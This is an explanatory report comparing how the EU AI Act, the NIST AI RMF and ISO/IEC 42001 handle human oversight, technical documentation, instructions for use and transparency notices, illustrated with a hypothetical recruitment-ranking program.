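# Human oversight, incident reporting and transparency documentation in the EU AI Act and the NIST and ISO frameworks

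## The three frameworks and the duties they share

Human oversight, incident reporting and transparency documentation are duties of organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Human oversight means that named people can understand an AI system's output, watch the system in use, override it and stop it. Incident reporting means telling someone outside the team, often a public authority, that the system has caused harm. Transparency documentation describes what the system is for, how its maker tested it and where it fails. Versions of all three duties appear in the European Union's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI RMF), and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

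The three frameworks share much of their vocabulary, but they are different kinds of document. The AI Act is a product law, and breaking it can lead to a fine. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its work with AI, and auditors can certify organisations that follow it.

An example helps to keep them apart. A software vendor sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. An employer buys it, and its recruiters use the ranking to decide whom to interview. The vendor knows how the program works but never meets the applicants, while the employer meets some of them but knows rather little about the program.

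### The AI Act: who and what it covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies directly, without national legislation. Lawmakers modelled it on European product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Manufacturers of these goods must show that their products meet the legal requirements, mark them "CE", monitor how they perform after sale, and withdraw or recall any that prove dangerous. The AI Act applies the same procedure to software. Article 3 defines conformity assessment, CE marking, post-market monitoring, withdrawal and recall. The current definitions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

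For most purposes, the Act regulates a system together with its use. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A ranked list of job candidates is clearly such an output. The system's "intended purpose" is the use the provider specifies, including in sales material, instructions for use and technical documentation. A vendor that promises in a brochure to find the best candidates automatically therefore helps determine its own legal position under the Act.

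Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU. A Boston vendor that sells to employers in the EU is a provider, and a Swiss company that ranks applicants on its own servers is covered if people in the EU use the output, for example in its Lyon office.

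A company can also hold both roles. If the employer pays a contractor to build a ranking tool and then runs it under the employer's own name, the employer is both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. The Act calls the applicants, who hold neither role, "affected persons" and covers those located in the Union.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. The vendor can therefore build and test prototypes on old application files without having to comply with the Act, though data protection law still applies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a pilot on live applicants. Article 2(11) lets member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does, and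 collective agreements may do the same.

### High-risk systems and general-purpose models

The duties on documentation, oversight and logs attach mainly to high-risk AI systems, and Article 6 sets out two ways for a system to be high-risk. One applies when the system is a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, which excludes features that only add convenience or tune performance. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts as a safety component. The Omnibus also moved machinery into the group of products for which sectoral law, rather than the AI Act, will contain most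 of the AI requirements.

A system can also qualify as high-risk through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including the applicant-ranking software. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, classify tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law-firm briefing. They also extend the employment category to freelancers, platform workers and the self-employed.

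DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that a system may still be high-risk where a human is formally responsible, if its output heavily influences which candidates advance. It may therefore not be enough for a vendor to argue that its software decides nothing because a recruiter always makes the final choice. That seems right when the software ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20, because the ranking has in practice decided the outcome for the other 380.

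Article 6(3) contains an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but it does not cover systems that profile people. The vendor therefore cannot use it, because scoring individuals on their likely performance at work is a standard case of profiling. A provider that does rely on the exception must document its assessment before release and register the system in an EU database.

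The Act defines general-purpose AI models separately because it regulates them before anyone has chosen a use for them. Such a model shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many downstream systems. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. If the vendor builds its ranking program on another company's language model, that company is the provider of the model and the vendor is the provider of the system. The model's provider has duties under a different chapter of the Act, and has extra duties if the model poses systemic risk, which means roughly that it is among the most capable models and could do harm at scale across the market. The vendor is still responsible for the whole ranking program, including the behaviour of the language model it did not train.

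### When the AI Act's duties begin

The Act's rules start to apply in stages. The Digital Omnibus moved the dates of the stages that matter most for the example because, according to its recitals, the technical standards that providers were to rely on were late, and so were the national authorities that were to supervise providers. The fixed dates are now as follows.

| Duties | Apply from | Date before the Digital Omnibus |
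|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Article 50: transparency towards people who meet AI systems or AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems under Annex III, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus attached one transitional rule to Article 50. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the duty in Article 50(2) to mark AI-generated content. For high-risk systems, the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is in a different chapter, so its starting date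 has to be determined separately.

The vendor and the employer thus have until 2 December 2027, and possibly much longer. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only once the system's design changes significantly. "Operator" includes deployers, so the grace period covers the employer as well as the vendor. The prohibitions in Article 5 still apply to both old and new systems.

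Under Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, whether a system falls outside the high-risk rules depends on when the first unit of its "type and model" lawfully reached the EU market. If the vendor makes its first sale in March 2027, an employer that buys the same version in 2029 also gets a system outside those rules, with no further certification, provided the design has stayed the same. The language comes from physical goods, which have identifiable units, and fits less well with a program that runs on the vendor's servers and that every customer reaches through a browser.

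A significant change to the design ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply in full, including with the conformity assessment requirement. It is hard to tell which changes are significant because the operative text does not define the term. Recital 177 of the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. But a system from before the deadline will usually have had no such assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with.

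A new colour scheme is not a significant change, but rebuilding the program so that it also ranks existing staff for promotion clearly is. Replacing the underlying language model would almost certainly be significant too. Retraining the same ranking model every quarter on fresh applications is harder to classify. Recital 39 is little help, since it refers in one place to a design that "remains unchanged" and in another to "any significant change". A cautious vendor would assume that the Act applies if retraining noticeably shifts the rankings.

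The grace period gives vendors an incentive to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged, even where a redesign would make the ranking fairer. It is unclear how many vendors can do this, because customers expect software to improve. If a high-risk system is intended for use by public authorities, however, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed. A private employer that bought the ranking program in 2027 therefore has no fixed end date, unlike a city council that bought the same program.

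### The NIST AI RMF: voluntary guidance

NIST is a US federal agency that works on measurement, standards and technical guidance. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed it to produce an AI risk management framework, and it released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) states that use is voluntary and that organisations may apply it to varying degrees. It is meant for any sector and any type of use. NIST does not issue certificates to organisations that follow it.

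The core of the NIST framework consists of four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and lines of responsibility across an organisation. Map establishes the context of a particular system, including its purpose and the people it may affect. Measure involves testing and tracking the risks identified during Map, and Manage involves deciding what to do about them, which includes responding when something goes wrong. Govern applies throughout the other three functions, which can be applied to one system at one stage of its life.

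The framework addresses "AI actors", a term it takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, from design to daily operation. The vendor and the employer are both AI actors. The framework does not require either to give the other anything, whereas many duties under the AI Act depend on who is the provider and who is the deployer. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, announced a report on a meeting about AI incidents with more than 400 participants. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

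The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use the term in place of "AI". In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to revise version 1.0 of the framework and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The graphic accompanying the announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

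Version 1.0, from 2023, remains the current text because the draft is still out for comment. Meanwhile, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists two supplements, a profile for generative AI released in July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a standard for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, not a product or a model. ISO uses the term "management system" for the policies, objectives, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation steers some part of its work. Companies know this type of standard from ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. The scope of ISO/IEC 42001 includes establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving such a system for AI (ISO/IEC, 2026). Organisations of any size and type can use the standard if they provide or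 use products or services that contain AI.

The vendor and the employer can therefore each adopt it for their own processes. Certification also covers processes. An outside auditor checks whether the vendor has the required ones and follows them. The resulting certificate is about how the vendor manages AI, but a buyer could easily misread it as a finding that the ranking program picks good candidates or treats them fairly.

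Adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract, and the vendor then owes that customer compliance. In practice, the standard is more binding than the NIST framework and less binding than the EU AI Act. No authority enforces it, but a certified company can lose its certificate, while a company that only says it follows the NIST framework faces no comparable loss.

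European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001:2023 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 in March 2026. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the British catalogue entry, confirms that the requirements and guidance are identical to those of 2023. European adoption did not make the standard a route to compliance with the AI Act. The entry from EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, lists "None" under related EU directives or regulations.

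### From documentation to incident and back

The duties in all three texts are easiest to understand as a sequence. Documentation states what the system should do and where it fails, and overseers act on that information. Logs, which the system generates automatically while it runs, record what happened. Incident handling covers responding to harm, reporting it where a rule requires that, and correcting the documentation. This order is hard to see in the AI Act because technical documentation is in Article 11, logs in Article 12, instructions for use in Article 13 and human oversight in Article 14, while monitoring after release and incident reports come some sixty articles later.

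In the example, the vendor finds during testing that its program underrates applicants whose qualifications come from outside the EU. It records this in the technical documentation and warns the employer in the instructions for use. The employer tells its recruiters to read those applications in full, regardless of rank. The log shows that the program ranked a Brazilian engineer 212th and that the recruiter left her there. Months later she complains. The employer goes through the logs, finds forty similar cases and informs the vendor. If the pattern amounts to unlawful discrimination, it may also have to be reported to an authority. The vendor then corrects the program and rewrites the warning, which was evidently too weak.

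Each step relies on the one before it. If the vendor had left the weakness out of the instructions, the recruiter would have had no particular reason to doubt rank 212, however much oversight training they had. Without logs, the employer would have had a single complaint and no way to find the other forty cases. And if the employer had dealt with its own forty cases and told no one, the vendor's other customers would have kept using the faulty ranking.

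Feedback to the provider from a system's use is part of the law as well as good practice. Article 3 of the AI Act defines post-market monitoring as the provider's collection and review of experience from use, to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a similar process under continual improvement, and the NIST framework includes one under its Manage function.

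The weak point is the exchange of information between the two companies. The vendor knows the program's limits first and has to explain them to the employer's recruiters. Evidence of harm, which the employer or a rejected applicant sees first, has to reach the vendor. Neither company has much commercial reason to share this information, because vendors do not like to advertise defects and employers do not like to put in writing that they may have discriminated. The AI Act makes some of this sharing compulsory, while under the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 it depends much more on each organisation's own decisions and the contract between them.

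## Technical documentation and instructions for use

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation (Article 11) and instructions for use (Article 13). The technical documentation lets an authority judge whether the system complies with the Act, and the instructions let the deployer operate and oversee the system. In the example, the vendor writes both documents, the employer receives only the instructions, and an authority can ask to see both.

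Researchers had developed similar documents before the Act. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, summarise a machine-learning model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Datasheets record where a dataset came from and how its makers collected it. The word "datasheets" also appears in Annex IV of the Act, for the description of training data.

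### The file for the authorities

The provider must draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and then keep it up to date. The documentation must show compliance clearly enough for national authorities and notified bodies, which are independent organisations designated by member states to assess products, to check it. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act lists in nine points.

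The technical documentation starts with a general description of the system, which covers its purpose and version, the software and hardware it works with, the forms in which the provider supplies it, and the user interface for the deployer's staff. The description also includes the instructions for use, so an authority that reads the documentation sees the same instructions the deployer received.

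The longest point covers development. The provider must explain the system's general logic, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom deployers will use it. It must also state what it designed the system to optimise. If the vendor of the ranking program trained it to predict whom earlier recruiters had interviewed, the vendor would have to state that the program optimises for agreement with those recruiters rather than for how well candidates would do the job.

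The same point covers the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data, any pre-trained models from other companies, cybersecurity, and the human oversight the system needs. The provider must describe its tests, including the metrics for accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts, and attach test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

The file also gives the system's expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups, and explains why the chosen metrics suit the system. It describes foreseeable unintended outcomes, the risk management system, relevant changes over the system's life and the plan for monitoring it after release. The provider lists the harmonised standards it applied, or describes in detail what it did instead, and adds a copy of its declaration that the system conforms to EU law.

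Annex IV specifies what the technical documentation must cover but sets no minimum level of performance. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider makes the first judgment of what that level is. Complete documentation can therefore describe a mediocre system. However, the provider must record its tests and its reasons, which an authority can later dispute.

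No outsider has to read a recruitment software vendor's technical documentation before the first sale, and perhaps none will until an applicant complains. Recruitment software goes through the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI, in which the provider examines its own documentation and concludes that the system complies. Annex VII describes a much more demanding procedure for some other systems. A notified body reads the documentation, can obtain full access to the training and test data where relevant, and must run tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.

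Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The same applies to the provider's quality management system documents, any decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity. Each member state must determine how these documents stay available if a provider on its territory goes bankrupt or closes before the ten years are up.

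It is unclear when the ten years begin, because Article 3 defines placing on the market as the first time a system becomes available on the Union market. A vendor that first sells a version in January 2028 could argue that it may discard the file in January 2038, even if an employer bought the same version in 2035 and still uses it. Article 18 also doesn't mention superseded versions of the file. A vendor that revises its documentation after every update would be wise to keep every version, because an authority investigating a rejection from 2029 will need the accuracy figures that applied in 2029.

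### The simplified form for smaller firms

Smaller firms may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that Article 11 requires the Commission to establish. Firms that choose this option must use the form, and notified bodies must accept it. The Act's original wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, offered the option only to small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups. These firms have fewer than 250 employees and stay under a limit on turnover or assets.

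The Digital Omnibus extended the option to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown that category but still have fewer than 750 employees and stay within a higher financial limit. In its recital 6, the European Union reasoned that these firms face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller ones, and that a growing company should not suddenly become subject to the rules for large enterprises.

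The simplified form changes how a firm presents the information, but Annex IV still determines the subjects it must cover. Article 13 does not simplify the instructions for use. A vendor with 40 employees may therefore give an authority a shorter file, but it must give recruiters the same information in its instructions as a vendor with 4,000. That seems right, since a small vendor's program can rank as many applicants as a large one's. The same argument counts somewhat against the shorter file, and how much information an authority loses will depend on how far the form condenses the sections on testing.

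### The instructions for the deployer

Article 13 first requires the system itself to be designed to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, so good instructions cannot make up for an unintelligible score. The instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Conciseness and completeness conflict here, because a recruiter with 400 applications to review will read two pages of instructions but probably not sixty, while a vendor worried about liability has a strong reason to write sixty.

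The minimum contents overlap with those of the technical documentation, but they are mostly about use.

| Subject | Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Instructions for use (Article 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | General logic, key choices and their rationale, trade-offs, architecture | Information that helps the deployer interpret the output, where applicable |
| Data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of training data | Specifications for input data and other relevant information on the data sets, when appropriate |
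| Accuracy | Overall and for specific groups, reasons for the metrics, signed test reports | Expected level and metrics, circumstances that affect them, performance for specific groups when appropriate |
| Risks | Foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk, risk management system | Circumstances of use or foreseeable misuse that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Human oversight | Assessment of the measures needed | The measures themselves |
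| Changes | Planned changes in detail, and relevant changes made over the system's life | Changes that the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment |
| Operation | Monitoring plan after release | Computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs |

The words "when appropriate" in the accuracy row may create a loophole. The technical documentation must cover accuracy for specific groups of people as far as this applies to the system, but the provider can leave this information out of the instructions if it decides that including it isn't appropriate. A provider might use this discretion to avoid advertising a weakness.

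Other parts of Article 13 make that decision hard to defend once the vendor knows about the problem. The instructions must include any known circumstance that may affect the expected accuracy, and any that may lead to risks to fundamental rights during the intended use. A program's tendency to underrate people with foreign qualifications plausibly falls under both. The gap is more serious when a vendor never tested for the problem, because it must then disclose the problem only if it was foreseeable.

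Article 11 does not give the employer a right to the technical documentation. The employer can negotiate for a copy in the contract, but the provider may refuse to reveal the system's design. Others outside the provider may be able to see the instructions for use, because Annex VIII requires the provider to submit them electronically when it registers the system in the EU database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

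### The entries for the ranking program

Suppose the vendor tests its program on 50 past vacancies with 200 applications each. Experienced recruiters read all 10,000 applications without seeing the program's ranking and mark 1,000 applicants as worth interviewing. The vendor then counts how many of those 1,000 the program placed in the top fifth of its lists, the first 40 names for each vacancy. The entries in the technical documentation might read as follows, with invented figures.

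> The program placed 820 of 1,000 suitable applicants (82%) in the top fifth of the ranking. The rate was 86% for applicants whose highest qualification came from the EU (731 of 850) and 59% for all others (89 of 150). Test report 17, signed by the head of testing on 4 October 2027, records these results. The provider rejected "share of applications sorted correctly" as a metric because the program scores 86.4% on it, while a program that shortlisted nobody would score 90%. The program underrates qualifications from outside the EU, probably because only 4% of applicants in the training data held one. An alternative design halved the gap between the two groups but lowered the overall rate to 76%. The provider kept the original design and relies on the oversight measure in the instructions for use.

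The entry on metrics shows why Annex IV requires the provider to justify them. The program sorted 8,640 of the 10,000 applications correctly, placing 820 suitable ones inside the top fifth and 7,820 unsuitable ones outside it. A vendor could therefore truthfully print "86% accurate" in its instructions. But recruiters considered 9,000 of the applicants unsuitable, so a program that shortlisted nobody would have been 90% accurate.

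The recruiters need something shorter, which they can apply while they work.

> Of every 100 applicants whom an experienced recruiter would interview, the program can be expected to place about 82 in the top fifth of the list. For applicants whose highest qualification comes from outside the EU, the expected figure is about 59. Recruiters should therefore read every application with a non-EU qualification in full, whatever its rank, and should not reject anyone on rank alone. The provider has not tested the program on vacancies with fewer than 50 applicants, or on applications in languages other than English, French and German.

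An authority can obtain both sets of entries, while the employer gets only the instructions. The employer therefore learns that the program is worse at assessing foreign qualifications, but not that the vendor turned down a more even-handed design. The employer might well have preferred that design, since a rejected applicant is likely to complain to the employer first. Annex IV requires the provider to record such trade-offs when it makes them to comply with the Act, but Article 13 doesn't include them in the minimum contents of the instructions.

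The vendor could also have written that "performance may vary between groups of applicants". This is true, but it would not have helped the recruiter who left the Brazilian engineer at rank 212, because it identifies neither the group nor the action to take. It is hard to call such a sentence complete or clear.

Neither set of entries includes a margin of error, and neither Annex IV nor Article 13 expressly requires one. The 59% figure comes from only 150 people, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 67%, and the true gap could be noticeably smaller or larger than the measured one. A careful vendor would add the interval to the file and perhaps replace "about 59" in the instructions with "between 50 and 70".

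These figures also matter after something has gone wrong because, under the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, whether a system has malfunctioned depends partly on the performance stated in its technical documentation. If the program finds 58% of suitable applicants with foreign qualifications in real use, it is performing about as documented, but a rate of 35% would be evidence of a malfunction.

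This gives a provider some reason to understate its system's performance, because a lower claim is easier to meet. But few employers will pay for a program whose provider predicts poor results, and an authority would also be entitled to ask why the provider considers a very low stated accuracy appropriate for recruitment. Providers are probably more tempted to understate the minor figures that customers don't compare, which likely include accuracy for small groups.

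### Documentation for general-purpose models

If the vendor builds its program on another company's language model, it depends on that company for part of its own technical documentation, because Annex IV requires the vendor to describe how it used, integrated or modified third-party tools and pre-trained systems. The Act therefore requires the model's provider to keep detailed documentation for authorities under Annex XI and to give companies that build on the model a shorter set of information under Annex XII.

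Annex XI covers the model's tasks, architecture, number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), licence and acceptable-use policy. It also covers design choices, training methods, the origin and selection of data, methods for detecting bias, computing resources and energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk add their evaluation strategies and results. Where applicable, they also describe the system architecture and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour from the model.

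Annex XII repeats the general description and adds practical details that a developer needs to connect the model to other software, such as the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs. It also includes the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated them. Its minimum contents do not include evaluation results or methods for detecting bias.

A voluntary code sets out a procedure for meeting the requirements of the two annexes. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so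 it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency duties.

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (archived by AGORA, 2025) commits signatories to document a model when they place it on the market, update the documentation, and keep previous versions for ten years after that placement. This resolves the question of old versions for models, but Article 18 leaves it open for high-risk systems. The code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

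Signatories may record the information on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers" (companies, such as the vendor, that integrate the model into their own systems). These recipients get different levels of detail.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
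| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Not included |
| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| How the provider cleaned and processed the data | Description | Description | Description |
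| Methods for addressing bias in the data | Description | Description | Not included |
| Maximum input size | Included | Not included | Included |

The row on bias matters for the ranking program because the vendor must assess potentially discriminatory impacts in its own technical documentation, but the standard information it receives doesn't cover what the model's provider did about bias in the training data. The vendor can still test the finished program, as in the example above, but if it finds a problem, it may not be able to tell whether the language model or its own work caused it.

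Under the code, downstream providers can request additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. A model provider that has signed the code has to answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. This commitment is useful, but the code also preserves the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information, and a model provider could well invoke that protection when asked about training data.

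Downstream providers should receive their standard information without a request. Authorities have to request theirs through the AI Office, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. The AI Office is thus entitled to the most detail but doesn't automatically hold any of it. Even the full entries may be brief, as the European Commission recommends 20 words for the model's architecture, 200 for measures against bias and 400 for the entire training process. Providers may write more, but one that keeps to these lengths can complete the form without revealing much.

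Providers of free and open-source models don't have to follow these measures if they meet the conditions in Article 53(2), unless the model poses systemic risk. A vendor that builds on an exempt model may find more technical detail published than any form would provide, but it can't rely on the code to require the provider to answer its questions. If the vendor modifies a model so much that it becomes the provider of the modified version, the code limits its documentation commitments to the modification.

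### What the NIST framework leaves open

The NIST framework also asks for documentation. Many of the desired outcomes that NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out under the four functions end in some form of the word "documented". Under MAP 2.2, an organisation documents the limits of a system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help those who make decisions with it. This purpose is close to that of the Act's instructions for use. MEASURE 2.8 covers risks to transparency and accountability. Under MEASURE 2.9, the organisation explains, validates and documents the model and interprets its output in context.

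Some of the outcomes go beyond Annex IV. MEASURE 1.1 includes documenting the risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure. If the vendor in the example had never tested for age discrimination, it would have to record that, because readers can easily miss such a gap in a list of completed tests. NIST also expects performance assessments to include measures of uncertainty, so the vendor's records would include the interval of 51% to 67%.

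A companion guide, the Playbook, gives practical suggestions for each outcome. For MAP 2.2, NIST suggests documenting conditions outside the intended use, testing people and the system together in near-real conditions, and checking whether users understand the output correctly. For MEASURE 2.8, it suggests keeping statistics on override rates, complaints and response times. For MEASURE 2.9, the suggestions include error rates across demographic groups, decision thresholds and model cards. Following all of these suggestions would produce very good documentation, in places better than the Act requires.

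An organisation using the NIST Playbook can also do hardly any of this documentation, because NIST describes the Playbook as voluntary and invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as suit them. The outcomes also don't specify who should write the documentation. Under MAP 2.2, for example, information "is documented", but this could be done by the vendor or the employer, and each could reasonably assume that the other has done it. Articles 11 and 13 of the Act both assign the task to the provider.

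### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers "documented information" in general. An organisation must keep the records the standard requires and any others it considers necessary for its management system to work. It must review and approve these documents, control access to them and decide how long to keep them. The clause sets no fixed retention period comparable to the Act's ten years.

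The standard's Annex A lists controls, which are specific measures for managing AI. Under control A.6.2.7, the organisation determines what technical documentation each relevant group (such as users, partners or supervisory authorities) needs, and provides it in a suitable form. Under A.8.2, it determines and provides the information users of the system need. Guidance in Annex B suggests contents, including the intended purpose, technical limitations such as error rates, and how and when to override the system.

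Like the Act, these controls are based on the idea that different readers need different documents, but they leave the vendor to "determine" what the employer needs to know. The auditor examines whether the vendor made that decision and acted on it. An auditor may well question a poor decision, but has no list like the one in Article 13 to check the result against.

The organisation also writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, with reasons for including or excluding controls. A buyer can learn a good deal from this document. If the vendor excluded A.8.2, for example, the employer should ask why a company that sells software to recruiters sees no need to inform its users. However, the statement covers the vendor's management of AI and wouldn't normally include the ranking program's accuracy.

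If the vendor leaves the 59% figure out of all its documentation, the consequences depend on the framework. Under the Act, an authority can cite the missing entry in the technical documentation and, given what the vendor knew, defective instructions. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can object if the vendor's own procedures called for accuracy figures by group, or if its reasons for omitting them are unconvincing. Under the NIST framework, the vendor has neglected MEASURE 2.11, which covers documenting the results of fairness evaluations, but this has no consequences unless a contract or another law imposes them.

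### Templates and the cost of writing

NIST is working to make the contents of AI documentation more uniform. In July 2026 it published a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with templates for describing datasets and models. NIST plans to submit the text to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, through the US committee that takes part in it. Use would remain voluntary, but an organisation that claimed conformity would have to include the required items. On its project page, NIST invited comments until 16 September 2026 for the next, possibly final, revision.

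The draft doesn't cover whole AI systems, because NIST considers documentation practice at that level less mature. It defines a model as architecture and parameters, which excludes components such as output filters. For the ranking program, the template would therefore cover the language model but not the software that extracts qualifications from a CV, the rule that turns scores into ranks or the recruiter's screen. Any of these omitted parts could explain why the Brazilian engineer ranked 212th.

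In comments on an earlier outline, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had urged NIST to give clearer guidance on documenting systems, as reported in CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST is holding back for lack of literature on which to base a standard. This is a little worrying for providers in Europe, since Annex IV requires this kind of documentation for the entire system from December 2027.

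In the draft, Amironesei and Dunietz expect more extensive documentation to take roughly proportionally more time and money, and they note that extra steps can delay a release. But they also expect thorough records to save work later, because staff won't have to reconstruct earlier decisions, and say this can even speed up releases. Many stakeholders, most notably in industry, told NIST that standard formats would reduce the time, effort and expertise needed to write and read documentation. This is plausible, though they were giving an expectation and not a measured result. A vendor with 50 customers could answer one standard set of questions instead of 50 different questionnaires, and the employer could compare two ranking programs without first checking whether their makers meant the same thing by "accuracy".

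## Notices to affected people and disclosure to the public

Technical documentation and instructions for use pass between providers, deployers and authorities, and a job applicant doesn't normally receive either. The AI Act sets separate duties to inform applicants, and these are also called transparency duties.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at generated content. Article 26 requires notices to workers and to people subject to decisions made with a high-risk system. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of a particular decision. Articles 49, 53 and 71 require disclosure to the public.

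| Duty | Who discloses | To whom | When | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of interaction with AI, Art. 50(1) | Provider, through the system's design | People who interact with the system | At the latest at the first interaction | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, Art. 50(2) | Provider | Anyone who checks the content with suitable software | When the system generates the content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
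| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, Art. 50(3) | Deployer | People exposed to the system | At the latest at the first exposure | 2 August 2026 |
| Label on deepfakes and some published text, Art. 50(4) | Deployer | The audience | At the latest at the first exposure | 2 August 2026 |
| Notice to the workforce, Art. 26(7) | Employer | Workers' representatives and affected workers | Before use | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
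| Notice to people subject to decisions, Art. 26(11) | Deployer | Those people | Not specified | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision, Art. 86 | Deployer | The affected person | On request, with no stated time limit | Disputable (see below) |
| Registration, Arts. 49 and 71 | Provider, and deployers that are public authorities | The public, with exceptions | Before sale or use | Disputable (see below) |
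| Summary of training data, Art. 53(1)(d) | Provider of a general-purpose model | The public | By the model's release | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |

### Dealing with an AI system

Under Article 50(1), a provider must design an interactive system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define interaction as a two-way exchange of information or actions. A chatbot that asks applicants about their work experience clearly meets this definition. Article 50(1) does not cover a back-end decision-support system whose user sees only the output.

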